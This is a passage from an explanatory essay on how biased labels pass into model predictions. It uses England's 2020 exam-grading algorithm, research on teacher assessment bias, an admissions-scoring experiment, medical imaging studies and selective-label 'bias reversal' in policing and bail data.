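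Telling these pupils apart required looking at their work or their earlier results. Ofqual's *Further evaluation of summer 2020 awarding* (2020) concluded that appeals after results day had been essential because they would have provided evidence that the model lacked. The reversal made those appeals unnecessary, so no one counted how many outstanding pupils the model had marked down.

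## Were the past grades themselves biased?

People often cite England's 2020 grades as a case of a model that learned from biased human judgements. That description would suit an essay-marking program trained on teachers' grades. It suits England's model badly, because most of the past grades it used came from exams marked by people who did not teach the pupils. Teachers' judgements did enter the calculation, but mainly as new information about the pupils of 2020:

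| Input | Who produced it | What it determined |
|---|---|---|
| Past grades in the subject | Mostly exam boards' examiners, with some coursework marked by teachers | The school's expected spread of grades |
| Prior attainment | GCSE examiners (for A levels) and national tests at age 11 (for GCSEs) | The adjustment for a stronger or weaker year group, and the national totals |
| Rank order | Teachers in 2020 | Which pupil got which grade |
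| Centre assessment grades (CAGs) | Teachers in 2020 | Grades in small groups and at schools without a record |

None of these inputs recorded a pupil's sex, ethnicity or family income.

Teachers also had some influence on the older records. Lee and Newton (2021), in *Systematic divergence between teacher and test-based assessment*, a research review for Ofqual, point out that in England's former national tests for 14-year-olds, teachers chose which tier of the maths and science papers a pupil sat, which limited the level the pupil could reach. Some GCSEs have tiers too, so a teacher who underestimates a pupil can limit the pupil's grade even though an outside examiner marks the paper. But a prejudiced teacher had few ways to lower a pupil's A-level grade in 2018, whereas in 2020 the teacher could simply rank the pupil lower.

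So if the past grades were badly biased, the exams must be the main cause. Suppose a school has had no A* in chemistry for three years, and the model therefore denies one to its best pupil in 2020. The exams may have understated what earlier pupils knew. They may have been accurate, and those pupils did badly because the school had no specialist chemistry teacher. Or the old results may have been a fair record of earlier pupils but a poor guide to this one. All three explanations can be partly true, but the fault lies with the exams in the first, the teaching in the second, and the prediction in the third.

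### Did exams understate what some pupils knew?

If they did, the past grades had label bias, which could have come from the markers, the questions or the way schools prepared pupils.

Lee and Walter (2020) describe several studies of markers in *Equality impact assessment*, an earlier review for Ofqual. One found that science teachers gave higher marks to work they believed a boy had written. A study of A-level English literature and chemistry scripts found no sign that markers favoured either sex. Scottish researchers found no bias by sex or ethnicity in the marking of English scripts, but history scripts that seemed to come from girls tended to get higher marks. The A-level result is reassuring, although it covers only two subjects and dates from 1998.

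Even when exams are marked fairly, grades can be biased because the questions favour some groups of pupils. According to *Beyond "Fairness"* (Madaio, Mayfield and colleagues, 2021), older American admissions tests expected candidates to know about polo and regattas. Test designers look for such questions by comparing pupils from different groups who have the same estimated ability, and checking whether one group finds a question unusually hard. But the estimate of ability often comes from the rest of the same test, so this method can miss a bias that affects every question equally.

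Preparation also affects grades, as the exam boards already accept. Ofqual describes a "saw-tooth effect", in which results dip when a qualification changes because teachers know the new course less well and have fewer past papers. The boards use statistical predictions to protect the first pupils who take the new exam, in effect treating their marks as lower than they deserve. They correct for this between years but not between schools. If one school drills its pupils in exam technique and another does not, the grades will exaggerate the difference in how much chemistry the pupils know.

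To the extent that this explanation is right, the exam boards and Ofqual are to blame, and the remedy is to improve the exams or correct the grades before anyone uses them to train a model. There is little direct evidence of how large such a bias was in England's A levels and GCSEs.

### Did exams accurately record unequal schooling?

The 2019 GCSE results contained substantial gaps between groups, such as richer and poorer pupils, that earlier attainment did not explain. Lee and Newton think these gaps are much more likely to come from unequal opportunities than from prejudiced marking, because it is hard for prejudice to affect how exams are marked. This is a good argument about marking, but it does not rule out unfair questions or unequal preparation for the exam, and Lee and Newton say they keep an open mind about bias in tests.

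Better evidence comes from comparing tests with teachers' assessments of the same pupils. If only the tests were unfair to a group, teachers who saw its members' work every day should usually rate them higher than the tests did. Lee and Walter describe a study of about 17,000 seven-year-olds in which the differences between groups were broadly similar under both methods. Some gaps, such as the one between pupils with and without special educational needs, were slightly wider in the teachers' assessments. A study of about 6,000 eleven-year-olds also found that pupils' backgrounds often had similar effects on their test results and their teachers' assessments.

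This makes it less likely that the tests created the gaps, but teachers and tests could share a bias. In many of England's national assessments, teachers could also see the test results before making their own judgement, which would make the two agree more often. Most of this research also concerns children much younger than A-level pupils.

When the exam boards predict national GCSE results from tests taken at age 11, they leave out independent and selective schools, because pupils there get different results from other pupils with the same test scores. Better teaching could explain the difference, but so could exam coaching or more help at home.

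If the exams accurately measured what students knew, the blame for unequal grades lies with whatever made schooling unequal, such as poverty or a shortage of teachers. Raising the grades would not teach students what they had missed, and it would make the gaps in their learning harder to see. The remedy would be better teaching, or lower entry requirements for university applicants who had been taught badly.

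### Were the old grades accurate but a poor guide to the new pupil?

Unfair exams and unequal schooling would have lowered the same pupils' grades in an ordinary summer, but in 2020 pupils also lost the chance to do better than their school's past results by excelling in an exam. An outstanding chemist at a weak school could earn an A* in 2019 however earlier pupils had done, whereas in 2020 their results could rule it out.

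This explanation has the strongest evidence because it follows from the published calculation. The model could prevent her from getting an A* even if examiners had marked every earlier pupil perfectly and the school had taught them all well.

Here the people who designed the model and those who limited their choices are responsible. Correcting the old grades would not have helped her, because she needed the boards to consider evidence about her own work, either in the calculation or in a check before results day.

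Predictions based on a pupil's own record can also be unfair. Models such as those of Wyness and colleagues, which use earlier results, can predict grades that are too low for high achievers at state schools.

### How fairly do teachers judge different groups?

In larger groups, teachers' prejudices could do the most harm through the ranking. The Equality and Human Rights Commission warned Ofqual that predicted grades could have a lasting effect on disabled pupils and those from some ethnic minorities, according to PoliticsHome's *Equality body warns of future-limiting effects new grading system could have*.

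Researchers test for this kind of bias by comparing two results for the same pupil, one from a teacher who knows the pupil and one from an examiner who doesn't. English primary schools once produced such pairs for most 11-year-olds. *Test scores, subjective assessment and stereotyping of ethnic minorities* (Burgess and Greaves, 2009) analysed about 2.26 million pairs from 2002 to 2005. In the subject of English, teachers gave 71% of pupils the same level as the test, 15% one level lower and 9% one level higher.

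The table below first shows what share of pupils who reached level 4 in the English test, the expected standard for their age, had been rated lower by their teachers. The last column covers pupils at all levels and compares each group's chance of a lower teacher rating with that of white pupils at the same school with the same test level and similar backgrounds.

| Ethnic group | Teacher's rating below level 4 | Adjusted difference from white pupils |
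|---|---|---|
| White | 12.4% | – |
| Black Caribbean | 17.2% | +2.5 points |
| Black African | 18.3% | +1.7 points |
| Pakistani | 20.2% | +1.0 point |
| Bangladeshi | 18.1% | +0.2 points (not significant) |
| Indian | 13.8% | −1.8 points |
| Chinese | 13.3% | −1.9 points |

Teachers' ratings also differed by family income and special educational needs. Among pupils at level 4 in the test, teachers gave a lower level to 19.1% of those eligible for free school meals, compared with 11.8% of the rest. The gap was much wider for pupils with special educational needs but no formal statement of them, at 32.9% compared with 9.6% for pupils without such needs. (These figures are not adjusted for other characteristics.)

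Burgess and Greaves suggest that teachers rely on stereotypes based on local experience. They found that if a school's pupils from a particular ethnic group had scored one level higher in English the year before, teachers were 3.1 percentage points less likely to underrate this year's pupils from that group. If so, teachers informally judged pupils partly by the results of earlier pupils, as the 2020 model did by formula. But this can explain only a small part of the difference between groups. Taking the previous year's results into account reduced the difference for Black Caribbean pupils only from 3.3 to 2.9 points in the years they could compare.

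Some of the difference could arise even if teachers were perfectly fair. Suppose that average attainment is 60 in group A and 50 in group B, with a standard deviation of 10 in each. Luck on the day adds a random error to every test score, with a standard deviation of 5. Now take the pupils from both groups who score exactly 60. In group A, their average attainment is 60. In group B, it is

$$50 + \frac{10^2}{10^2 + 5^2} \times (60 - 50) = 58.$$

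A score of 60 is well above average for group B, so more of the group B pupils who got it scored above their true attainment by luck. A teacher who knew every pupil's attainment exactly would rate these pupils, on average, 2 points below the group A pupils with the same score. A study that treated test scores as exact measures of attainment would count this gap as bias.

Much of what Burgess and Greaves found fits this explanation just as well as it fits stereotyping. Teachers were less likely to underrate Indian and Chinese pupils, whose results are high on average. The link with the previous year's results also fits, because a group that did badly at a school last year will often do badly there again.

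A study of about 1.4 million 14-year-olds in Lee and Newton's review was less affected by this problem because it did not treat the test as the better measure. It compared pupils using either the average of the test and the teacher's assessment or earlier results. It found no significant bias by family income. Teachers rated Asian pupils lower than white pupils in English, but rated both Asian and Black pupils higher than white pupils in maths.

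### Are predicted A-level grades biased too?

Research on predicted A-level grades is closer to what teachers did in 2020. In *Student Sociodemographic and School Type Differences in Teacher-Predicted vs. Achieved Grades*, Leckie and Maragkou (2023) compared 465,723 teacher-predicted grades for 170,750 university applicants with the grades they achieved in 2019. 61% of the predictions were too high and 7.5% were too low, and the average prediction was 0.84 grades too high.

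Predictions were too high by 1.07 grades for Black applicants, 1.00 for Asian applicants and 0.77 for white applicants. They were also 0.29 grades more generous in the poorest areas than in the richest. This is partly because nobody can overpredict a pupil who gets an A*, so groups with high results have less room for generous predictions. After Leckie and Maragkou allowed for GCSE results, A-level subjects and university choices, the difference between the poorest and richest areas fell to 0.17 grades. After further adjustments, predictions were still more generous for Black and Asian applicants than for white ones.

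For other groups, the adjustments had the opposite effect. Predictions were almost equally generous for boys and girls at first, but after adjustment for GCSE results and subjects, they were 0.90 grades too high for girls and 0.75 for boys. Predictions from independent schools went from among the least generous (0.72 grades too high) to the most generous (0.90).

The difference between boys and girls need not come from prejudice. Leckie and Maragkou suggest that boys may improve more than girls in the last few months before the exams, which would make autumn predictions too low for boys relative to girls, even if they were accurate when made. Later research described by the University of Cambridge found that the gap was especially large among lower-achieving pupils, perhaps because their results are harder to predict. Maragkou told Times Higher Education, in *‘Bias’ in predicted A-level grades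 casts doubt on admissions role*, that deliberate favouritism was very unlikely, but that teachers might be relying on impressions of pupils' characteristics.

Poorer pupils with high grades may be an exception to the general pattern. In *Minority report*, Murphy and Wyness (2020) found from three years of university applications that these pupils were more likely than their richer peers to get predictions that were too low. Applicants with low predictions were then more likely to enrol on courses for which they were overqualified. The difference between richer and poorer pupils was small. Lee and Walter report that it was about 1.1 percentage points in *Predicted grades*, an earlier analysis of 858,835 applicants by Wyness (2016). Luck could account for part of it, as in the two-group example, because top-grade pupils from a lower-scoring group are more likely than those from a higher-scoring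 group to have done better than anyone could reasonably have expected.

### What do these studies imply about the 2020 rankings?

Researchers have not found one group that teachers always favour. Lee and Newton reviewed 22 studies of teachers' assessments and found that teachers usually rated girls higher than boys with the same test results. Teachers rated pupils with special educational needs lower in nearly every analysis that covered them. The results for ethnicity went in both directions. In British studies, teachers often rated poorer pupils lower than their test results, but predictions for university were more generous to them.

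Assessing what a pupil can do now differs from predicting a future grade, especially as the university admissions service encourages optimistic predictions. The studies of assessment also mostly involved younger children. In 2020, teachers had to predict grades that would count as results, and neither kind of research matches that task.

An apparent preference for one group is sometimes a preference for certain behaviour. In one American study, teachers favoured girls over boys with the same test scores, but the difference almost disappeared once the researchers controlled for earlier teachers' ratings of the children's behaviour. A teacher who ranks a diligent pupil above a disruptive one who knows as much chemistry would produce the same pattern.

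Lee and Walter found no research specifically on bias in rankings. They reasoned that a teacher who overestimates one of two equally able pupils will probably rank that pupil higher. This is true when the two pupils are in the same class. But if a teacher overestimates every pupil in a class by a grade, their ranking stays the same, and much of the generosity that researchers measure may be this uniform kind.

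Where biases within a class exist, they seem to be small. One study in the review found differences of about a tenth of a grade between boys and girls in teachers' GCSE estimates, in favour of boys in science and girls in English. Small biases still matter when the number of each grade is fixed. Suppose a large class has equal numbers of boys and girls, with the same spread of attainment, and the teacher overrates the girls by a tenth of a grade. If pupils are evenly spread between the grade boundaries, about one girl in 20 will gain a grade and one boy in 20 will lose one, without changing the school's overall results.

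### Why Ofqual did not correct for bias against groups

Ofqual considered adjusting the standard for different groups of pupils, by sex, ethnicity, disability or family background, so that the gaps between groups matched those of earlier years. It proposed not to do this, and 64% of respondents to its consultation agreed and 17% disagreed. It gave teachers guidance on avoiding unconscious bias and required at least two teachers, including the head of department, to sign off each set of judgements.

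Ofqual's main reason was that it could not tell which schools had submitted biased rankings, or how biased they were. The numbers support this. In a class of 15 boys and 15 girls whose attainment has a standard deviation of one grade, the difference between the two averages varies by chance with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{15} + \frac{1}{15}} \approx 0.37 \text{ grades}.$$

A bias of a tenth of a grade would be impossible to detect. The boards could have estimated a national average bias, but correcting for it at every school would have penalised girls whose teachers had ranked them fairly.

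An adjustment would also have moved some pupils above others because of their sex or ethnicity, and Ofqual had promised not to change how schools ranked their pupils. It added that no such adjustment had been made before in England. The closest comparison is from 2017, when the exam boards slightly raised the share of top grades in A-level French, German and Spanish because native speakers were taking these subjects. But that change moved the grade boundaries for all pupils, whether or not they were native speakers.

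Another problem with the proposed adjustment was that it would have used past exam results as the standard for correcting teachers' judgements. If the exams had been unfair to a group and teachers had judged its members correctly, the adjustment would have reintroduced that unfairness. Critics who thought the past grades were biased therefore had no reason to want it.

### Is it enough that a gap does not widen?

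Ofqual also argued that the model should not widen existing gaps. If schools' intakes changed little, each school would get roughly its usual results, so the gap between schools with many poor pupils and schools with few would stay about the same.

This argument works for gaps between schools but not for gaps within them. Suppose a school has ten richer and ten poorer pupils and usually gets ten As, six for the richer pupils and four for the poorer. If teachers rank the poorer pupils too low, the split might become seven and three. The school still gets ten As, but the gap has doubled from two to four. Ofqual could rule this out only by looking at individual pupils' results, and when its researchers did, they found little overall change in the gaps.

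Critics can accept all this and still object that a model which keeps a gap the same size reproduces it for another year. Madaio and colleagues argue more generally that AI systems in education can reproduce injustice even if they perform equally well for every group, because the outcomes they predict may themselves be the product of an unfair system.

On its own, this objection applies to exam grades as much as to the 2020 model. Anyone who rejects an accurate forecast of unequal results should also object when universities select pupils by exam results in an ordinary year.

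The objection has more force against the model because the model based the gap between schools largely on their past results. Suppose 30% of pupils at one school usually get an A, and 10% at another. In an exam year, the second school's share might rise to 15% because its pupils worked harder or had a better teacher. In 2020, if those pupils' GCSEs were no better than those of earlier pupils and their classes were large, the calculation kept the share close to 10%, whatever they had learned since their GCSEs.

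## How does bias in labels reach a model's predictions, and when does it not?

In the two-group example, the assessors took 5 points off everyone in group B, and a model whose only feature was the group reproduced the full 5-point deduction. If the model instead had no information that differed between the groups, and the groups were equally large, it would predict 57.5 for everyone, the average of 60 and 55. Every prediction would be 2.5 points too low, but neither group would be at a disadvantage to the other. The assessors are equally biased in both cases, but their bias produces a gap between the groups' predictions only when the model has information that distinguishes them.

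*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) derives a formula for how much of the bias in labels reaches a model's predictions.

### From biased labels to biased predictions

Suppose a university trains a model on the scores its admissions officers gave to past applicants. Each recorded score is the score the applicant deserved plus an error. The error averages $d_m$ for men and $d_f$ for women. Among applicants of the same sex, the error is unrelated to anything else in the application.

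A model that minimizes squared error predicts the average recorded score of applications that look alike to it. For applications with contents $x$, let $\mu(x)$ be the average deserved score and $\pi(x)$ the share that come from men. The average error among them is

$$\pi(x)\,d_m + (1-\pi(x))\,d_f = d_f + (d_m - d_f)\,\pi(x),$$

so the model predicts

$$\nu(x) = \mu(x) + d_f + (d_m - d_f)\,\pi(x).$$

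To measure bias, Isley and colleagues borrowed a method from research on hiring discrimination, in which researchers send employers applications that are identical except for signs of the applicant's sex or race. They compare the model's predictions for a male and a female version of each application. The term $d_f$ is the same in both predictions, so it disappears when one is subtracted from the other. On average, this leaves

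$$\text{bias}(\nu) = \text{bias}(\mu) + (d_m - d_f)\,(\pi_{\text{male version}} - \pi_{\text{female version}}).$$

The first term is the bias the model would have if it had learned from correct scores. The rest is the difference in average error between men and women, multiplied by how strongly the inputs reveal the applicant's sex.

In the two-group example, the difference in error is 5 points. If the model is given the group directly as an input, the last bracket is 1 and all 5 points reach the prediction. If switching an application from group B to group A only raises the apparent probability of group A from 0.4 to 0.6, the bracket is 0.2 and 1 point reaches the prediction.

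The formula assumes that the error depends only on the group, but this is often false for yes-or-no labels. Suppose officers reject 20% of the women who deserve a place and make no other mistakes. A woman who has a 90% chance of deserving a place, judging by her application, then has a 72% chance of a recorded "yes", a loss of 18 percentage points. A woman with a 10% chance loses 2 points. *How to be fair?* (2024) proves that, when errors depend only on the group and the true label, the recorded probability is a straight-line function of the true probability within each group. The slope in this example is 0.8, so the women with the strongest applications lose the most.

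### An experiment with admissions scores

Isley and colleagues tested the formula on 1,112 applications to a large master's programme in public policy from the 2025–26 admissions round. Admissions officers had scored each one from 4 to 20, and most scores were between 10 and 17. The researchers treated these scores as correct. They added a random amount averaging $b$ points to every man's score and subtracted a similar amount from every woman's, with $b$ ranging from 0 to 2.5. When $b$ was 2.5, the changes favoured men over women by an average of 5 points.

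The models' inputs were some structured data, such as test scores, and embeddings of the applicants' essays, CVs, transcripts and recommendation letters. Gender was not a separate input. An embedding is a long list of numbers that represents a text, so that texts with similar content have similar numbers.

A model could predict gender from these embeddings almost perfectly. Its AUC was 99.6%, which means that, given a randomly chosen man and woman, it would rate the man as more likely to be male 99.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers then used language models to rewrite the applications with different names, pronouns, titles and other signs of gender. Switching from the female to the male version raised the estimated probability that the applicant was a man by 0.91 on average.

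According to the formula, the artificial advantage should then add $2b \times 0.91$ points to the male version's lead, or about 4.6 points when $b$ is 2.5. The measured bias closely followed this prediction. If the university had admitted the 20% of applicants with the highest predicted scores, the share of women among them would have fallen to almost zero at the highest setting. The average original score of the admitted class would also have fallen, because less qualified men would have replaced better qualified women.

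A 5-point lead is very large when most applicants score between 10 and 17, so we can infer little about the effect of a typical bias from the near disappearance of women. The more useful finding is that the model's predictions reproduced about nine tenths of the bias, although its data didn't identify which applicants were men.

Some other embeddings pass on less of the bias. With an open-source embedding model, Isley and colleagues could still predict gender with an AUC of 98.2%, but switching versions changed the apparent probability by only 0.67. The AUC measures how well a model can sort real applicants, who may differ in many ways, whereas the formula depends on how far the prediction of gender moves when only the explicit signs of gender change. Two sets of inputs can therefore predict gender almost equally well and still pass on different amounts of bias.

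The group in the formula does not have to be a sex or an ethnicity. In another test, the researchers gave the advantage to applicants who had studied business, economics or engineering, most of whom were men. Models that relied on a list of admissions criteria, and could barely detect gender, still learned to overvalue those subjects. Their predictions hardly changed between the male and female versions, so the usual test for discrimination would not have detected a problem. But the admitted class got weaker as the advantage grew.

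### What happens when the inputs do not reveal the group?

Medical imaging provides evidence about the opposite case, because some scans reveal more about a patient than others. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, studied 11 combinations of an image collection and a characteristic such as age or sex. In each, they mislabelled a random 25% of one group's diseased patients as healthy. They then trained models on these labels and tested the models against the correct labels.

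The false labels caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy when a model's AUC for identifying the affected group was below 0.9. Above that, the group lost more accuracy the easier it was to identify. Jones and Glocker explain that a model that cannot separate the groups has to use the same rule for both, so it mostly learns the correct rule from the patients with correct labels.

However, every combination above 0.9 used chest X-rays and every one below it used pictures of skin or the retina, so something else about the images could account for part of the difference.

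Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, avoided this problem by using one collection of mammograms throughout. Their models had to identify dense breast tissue. The researchers chose one group at a time and falsely labelled 30% of its patients in the second-densest category as not dense. Some of the groups consisted of images from one manufacturer's machines, which a model could identify perfectly. Others were random thirds of the collection, which no model could identify. The table gives the share of dense images in the affected group that the model detected:

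| Group with false labels | AUC for identifying the group | Detected after training on correct labels | Detected after training on false labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fujifilm images | 1.00 | 92.3% | 75.0% |
| GE images | 1.00 | 91.4% | 78.0% |
| Hologic images | 1.00 | 91.5% | 89.8% |
| A random third | 0.50 | 91.6% | 91.0% |

The Hologic images look like an exception because of how the researchers chose the cut-off, the score above which an image counts as dense. They used correctly labelled images to choose one cut-off for all the groups. Hologic machines produced 89% of the collection and most of these correctly labelled images, so the chosen cut-off compensated for the lower scores that the false labels had given Hologic images. Fujifilm supplied fewer than 3% of the images, too few to shift the cut-off in the same way.

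In practice, the images used to choose a cut-off are likely to contain the same false labels. When Stanley and colleagues simulated this, detection fell to about 83% in all three random groups, including the two whose labels were correct. For Hologic images, detection fell to 51.8%. So when the inputs don't reveal which group an image belongs to, false labels can harm all groups equally, but that harm can still be large.

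Ceccon and colleagues changed a fifth of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative and found that models' predictions were fairer to that group when it was left out of the training data. The models then learned only from the other group's correct labels, which works only if the same rule suits both groups.

### Can accurate labels produce a similar bias?

The first term in the formula, the bias under true labels, is not necessarily zero. In the admissions experiment it was −0.64 points, with a margin of 0.56, meaning that the model scored the male version of an application lower than the female version before the researchers added any advantage for men.

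Isley and colleagues suggest that the embeddings left out something relevant. Suppose that public service raises an applicant's deserved score by 2 points, and that half the women but only a quarter of the men have done any. If the model can detect gender but not public service, it will add each group's average, which is 1 point for every woman and 0.5 for every man. A woman and a man with the same record will then get predictions half a point apart, even though every past score was correct.

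The officers' own scores fit this explanation. Among men and women who were similar on 396 criteria from the admissions process, the officers scored men 0.17 points higher on average, a difference that was not statistically significant. So the model was biased against men even though there was little sign that the officers were.

Amazon built an internal hiring program that reportedly marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". The usual explanation is that past hiring decisions favoured men, but Isley and colleagues point out that missing information about the candidates could have had the same effect. We cannot tell which explanation is right from the penalty alone, and the remedies differ, because correcting the old decisions would not supply the missing information.

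### Errors in a school's past results

England's exam model did not use pupils' sex, ethnicity or family income, but it always used the school they attended. For an error that affects one school's grades, the last bracket in the formula is therefore 1, and the full error appears in the model's predictions.

The calculation $P_k = c_k + r\,(q_k - p_k)$ includes the school's past share of grades, $c_k$, in full. If the recorded share is 6 percentage points too low, the prediction is also 6 points too low.

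In Ofqual's example school, 19.1% of past pupils had an A or better, and the model predicted 22.4% for 2020. Suppose fairer exams would have given an A or better to 25% of the past pupils, about five more out of 89. The prediction would have been

$$25 + 0.89 \times (22.5 - 18.8) = 28.3\%.$$

In a group of 35 pupils, this is 9.9, which rounds to ten, compared with eight from the uncorrected record. The pupils ranked 9th and 10th therefore get a B instead of an A because examiners marked earlier pupils' papers too harshly.

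Rounding can remove a small error or enlarge it. If the past share were 1 point too low, the school would still get eight such grades before the national adjustment. An error of 2 points would lower one pupil's result by a whole grade.

An error linked to a characteristic that wasn't an input to the model could still affect its predictions if schools differ in that characteristic. Suppose past exams had lowered girls' share of As by 6 percentage points and left boys' grades unchanged. At a girls' school, the past share of As would be 6 points too low, and so would the share predicted for the girls of 2020. At a mixed school with equal numbers of girls and boys, it would be 3 points too low, and the students who lost As would be those the teachers had ranked just below the last A, some of whom might be boys. The model would therefore preserve the bias between single-sex schools but only partly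 preserve it within mixed ones.

Less of the error reached the final grades in small groups, where teachers' grades replaced some or all of the statistical prediction. In the German class, where the model had a weight of 0.4, a 6-point error in the past results would shrink to 2.4 points. In a group small enough to keep its teachers' grades, none of the error would affect the final grades, but any bias in the teachers' grades would.

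A model that predicted every pupil's grade from the national table, regardless of school, would have greatly reduced these errors, because one school's unfair results hardly change a table that covers the whole country. But it would also have left out the effects of good and bad teaching. Ofqual's example school did better than its pupils' GCSEs predicted. The model could not separate the effect of better chemistry lessons from that of an exam that happened to suit the pupils, so it had to include both or neither.

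### Why errors in prior attainment mostly cancel

The model used GCSE results only to compare the new pupils with the school's earlier ones. Suppose GCSEs always understate what this school's pupils can do, so that the expected share of As is 3 points too low for both year groups. The correct figures would be 21.8% for the past pupils and 25.5% for the new ones, but the difference would still be 3.7 points, so the prediction would not change.

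The cancellation is less exact if the error is in the GCSE scores themselves. Ofqual's model divided pupils into ten bands by their GCSE results. Imagine that every pupil at the example school, past and present, really belonged one band higher, except for those already at the top. According to the national table, the expected share of grades at A or better would rise by about 9 points for past pupils and 10 for the new ones:

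| | Recorded bands | Corrected bands |
|---|---|---|
| Expected of past pupils, $p_A$ | 18.8% | 27.5% |
| Expected of 2020 pupils, $q_A$ | 22.5% | 32.6% |
| Difference | 3.7 points | 5.0 points |
| Prediction, $P_A$ | 22.4% | 23.6% |
| Grades at A or better, out of 35 | 8 | 8 |

(The differences come from unrounded figures.)

The year groups gain unequally because moving from the second band to the top one matters more than moving between two low bands, and the new year group has a larger share of pupils in the second band. Even so, a large error in every pupil's record changes the prediction by just over 1 point and does not change anyone's grade.

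An error that affects only one year group does not cancel. If the GCSEs of the 2020 pupils alone had understated their expected share of As by 5 percentage points, the prediction would be too low by $0.89 \times 5$, or about 4.5 points. At this school, one fewer pupil would get an A.

If the school's pupils face the same disadvantage in both sets of exams, the model discards the error in their GCSEs but keeps the one in their A levels. For the same reason, it cannot use their GCSEs to detect or correct that disadvantage.

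### Why the national adjustment does not help

After calculating every school's grades, the exam boards moved the national grade boundaries to bring the country's results close to a target. This adjustment cannot correct a disadvantage that an unfair history gives one school relative to another.

Suppose 26% of pupils deserve an A in each of two equally large groups of schools. One group's records are correct, but the other's are 6 percentage points too low, so the model predicts 26% for the first group and 20% for the second, or 23% nationally. The boards' target came from the same past results, so it would also be about 23%, and the boundary would not move.

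Even with a correct target, the grades would be unfair. To raise the total from 23% to 26%, the boards would have to lower the boundary for an A in every school. If this raised both groups by about 3 points, they would finish with 29% and 23%. The national total would be right, but the first group would still be 6 points ahead.

At the example school, the pupils in 9th and 10th place had artificial marks of about 492 and 481, and an A provisionally needed 500. The boards could have given both an A by lowering the boundary to 481, but that would also have given an A to every other pupil in the country with a mark between 481 and 500, including those at schools whose records were already too generous. The single cut-off for mammograms had the same weakness, since even correctly labelled images did not help the model detect dense tissue in Fujifilm scans.

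### Do random errors disappear?

*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) notes that random errors, such as those of an erratic marker, harm models much less than errors linked to a group. In the admissions formula, $d_m - d_f$ is zero if the errors average the same for men and women, so how well the inputs reveal gender makes no difference.

Random errors cancel out only over many records, however, and a single school has few. Suppose ten of the example school's 89 past pupils were so close to the boundary that random marking errors gave each of them an even chance of an A. On average five would get one, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}$, or about 1.6 pupils. That is 1.8% of the school's record, or about 0.6 of an A in the new group of 35, which can be enough to change a pupil's grade after rounding.

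With 100 times as many pupils and the same rate of error, the standard deviation would be about 0.2% of the record. Random marking errors would therefore almost cancel out in Ofqual's national table, but not in one school's history. They would not favour any type of school on average, but chance errors in the marks of a school's earlier pupils would still affect the grades of its 2020 pupils.

### When a biased gatekeeper has the opposite effect

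A model trained on the results of prejudiced decisions sometimes favours the group those decisions harmed. Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, named this "bias reversal". It can happen with selective labels, where an earlier decision determines whose outcomes are recorded.

In the further maths example of selective labels, suppose the year group contains equal numbers of boys and girls with the same GCSE results. Within each sex, a quarter of the pupils would get 50 marks in the exam, a quarter 60, a quarter 70 and a quarter 80. The teacher knows what each pupil would get from their classwork, which is not in the data. The teacher enters boys who would get at least 60, but only girls who would get at least 70.

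The boys who sit the exam get 60, 70 or 80, an average of 70. The girls get 70 or 80, an average of 75. A model trained on these marks predicts 70 for boys and 75 for girls, although the average for everyone in the year is 65. If the school used the model to choose next year's class, it would prefer girls to boys with the same GCSEs.

The choice of label can turn this result around:

| What the model learns to predict | Pupils in the data | Boys | Girls |
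|---|---|---|---|
| Exam mark | Only those entered | 70 | 75 |
| Exam mark, with 0 for pupils not entered | Everyone | 52.5 | 37.5 |
| Whether the teacher enters the pupil | Everyone | 75% | 50% |

In the last two rows, the teacher's prejudice is part of the label, and the model reproduces it. In the first row, the labels are correct and the prejudice affects only who has a label. Rambachan and Roth prove that this distinction holds generally in their model. They note that developers of hiring software often use the human decision as the label, which passes any bias in that decision on to the software.

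Bias reversal does not make the predictions more accurate. In the example, the model overestimates boys by 5 marks and girls by 10. If the school relied on these predictions, some of the girls it chose would do much worse than expected.

In police searches, by contrast, prejudice produces more records of the disadvantaged group, not fewer. Suppose some pedestrians look the same in the police data, but an officer can tell from their behaviour whether they have a 10%, 30% or 50% chance of carrying something illegal. A third of Black pedestrians and a third of white pedestrians fall into each of these types. If officers search white pedestrians only when the chance is at least 40%, they find something in 50% of those searches. If they search Black pedestrians whenever the chance is at least 20%, they find something in 40%. A model trained on these results will rate Black pedestrians as less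 risky, although the true average is 30% for both groups. Prejudice makes the model's estimate for Black pedestrians more accurate, and if officers searched all of them, the estimate would equal the true average.

Rambachan and Roth's result depends on several assumptions. The gatekeeper must hold one group to a different standard but judge each person's chances fairly, apart from random mistakes. The gatekeeper must also have relevant information that the model lacks. If the teacher had used only recorded GCSE results, pupils of the same sex with the same results would have been treated alike, and the entrants would not have been unusually strong for their results. The recorded outcomes must also be accurate. An officer who plants evidence creates label bias, which the model can inherit.

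The model's inputs also have to include people's group or information that predicts it. Otherwise the effect can go in either direction. Forbidding a model to use race could therefore remove an advantage for the group that suffered discrimination, although people often expect such a ban to prevent discrimination.

### Does bias reversal happen with real data?

Rambachan and Roth illustrated their result with records from New York's "stop, question and frisk" programme, under which police could stop and search people in the street. The data covered more than 4 million stops from 2008 to 2013, including over 350,000 searches. Rambachan and Roth used only the stops that had led to a search, because the other records did not show whether the person was carrying anything illegal.

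They split these searches into two parts. With the first, they modelled the chance that a search would succeed, using the officer's stated reason for the stop and facts such as age, place and time. With the second, they imitated prejudiced officers. They kept the results of searches whose chance of success was above a threshold, which was lower for African Americans than for white people, and treated the rest as if they had never happened. They always kept half of the searches but varied African Americans' share of that half from 80% to 95%. They then trained new models on this altered data without the officers' reasons, which stood in for what only the officer knew.

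As the simulated officers became more prejudiced, fewer African Americans appeared in the half of people the new model rated as riskier. When Rambachan and Roth instead trained models to predict who would be searched, or who would be both searched and found with something illegal, more African Americans appeared in the riskier half as prejudice increased. All three results matched the theory.

The simulation shows that the effect can appear with realistic data, but the researchers built in the kind of prejudice their theory requires, and they started with people whom real officers had chosen to search. The results therefore do not show whether a model trained on the original police records would have favoured African Americans.

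Bail decisions are a better test of how much selective labels matter in practice. In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) studied defendants in New York City from 2008 to 2013. Judges released 76% of white defendants and 69% of Black defendants before trial. The outcome to predict was whether a released defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again.

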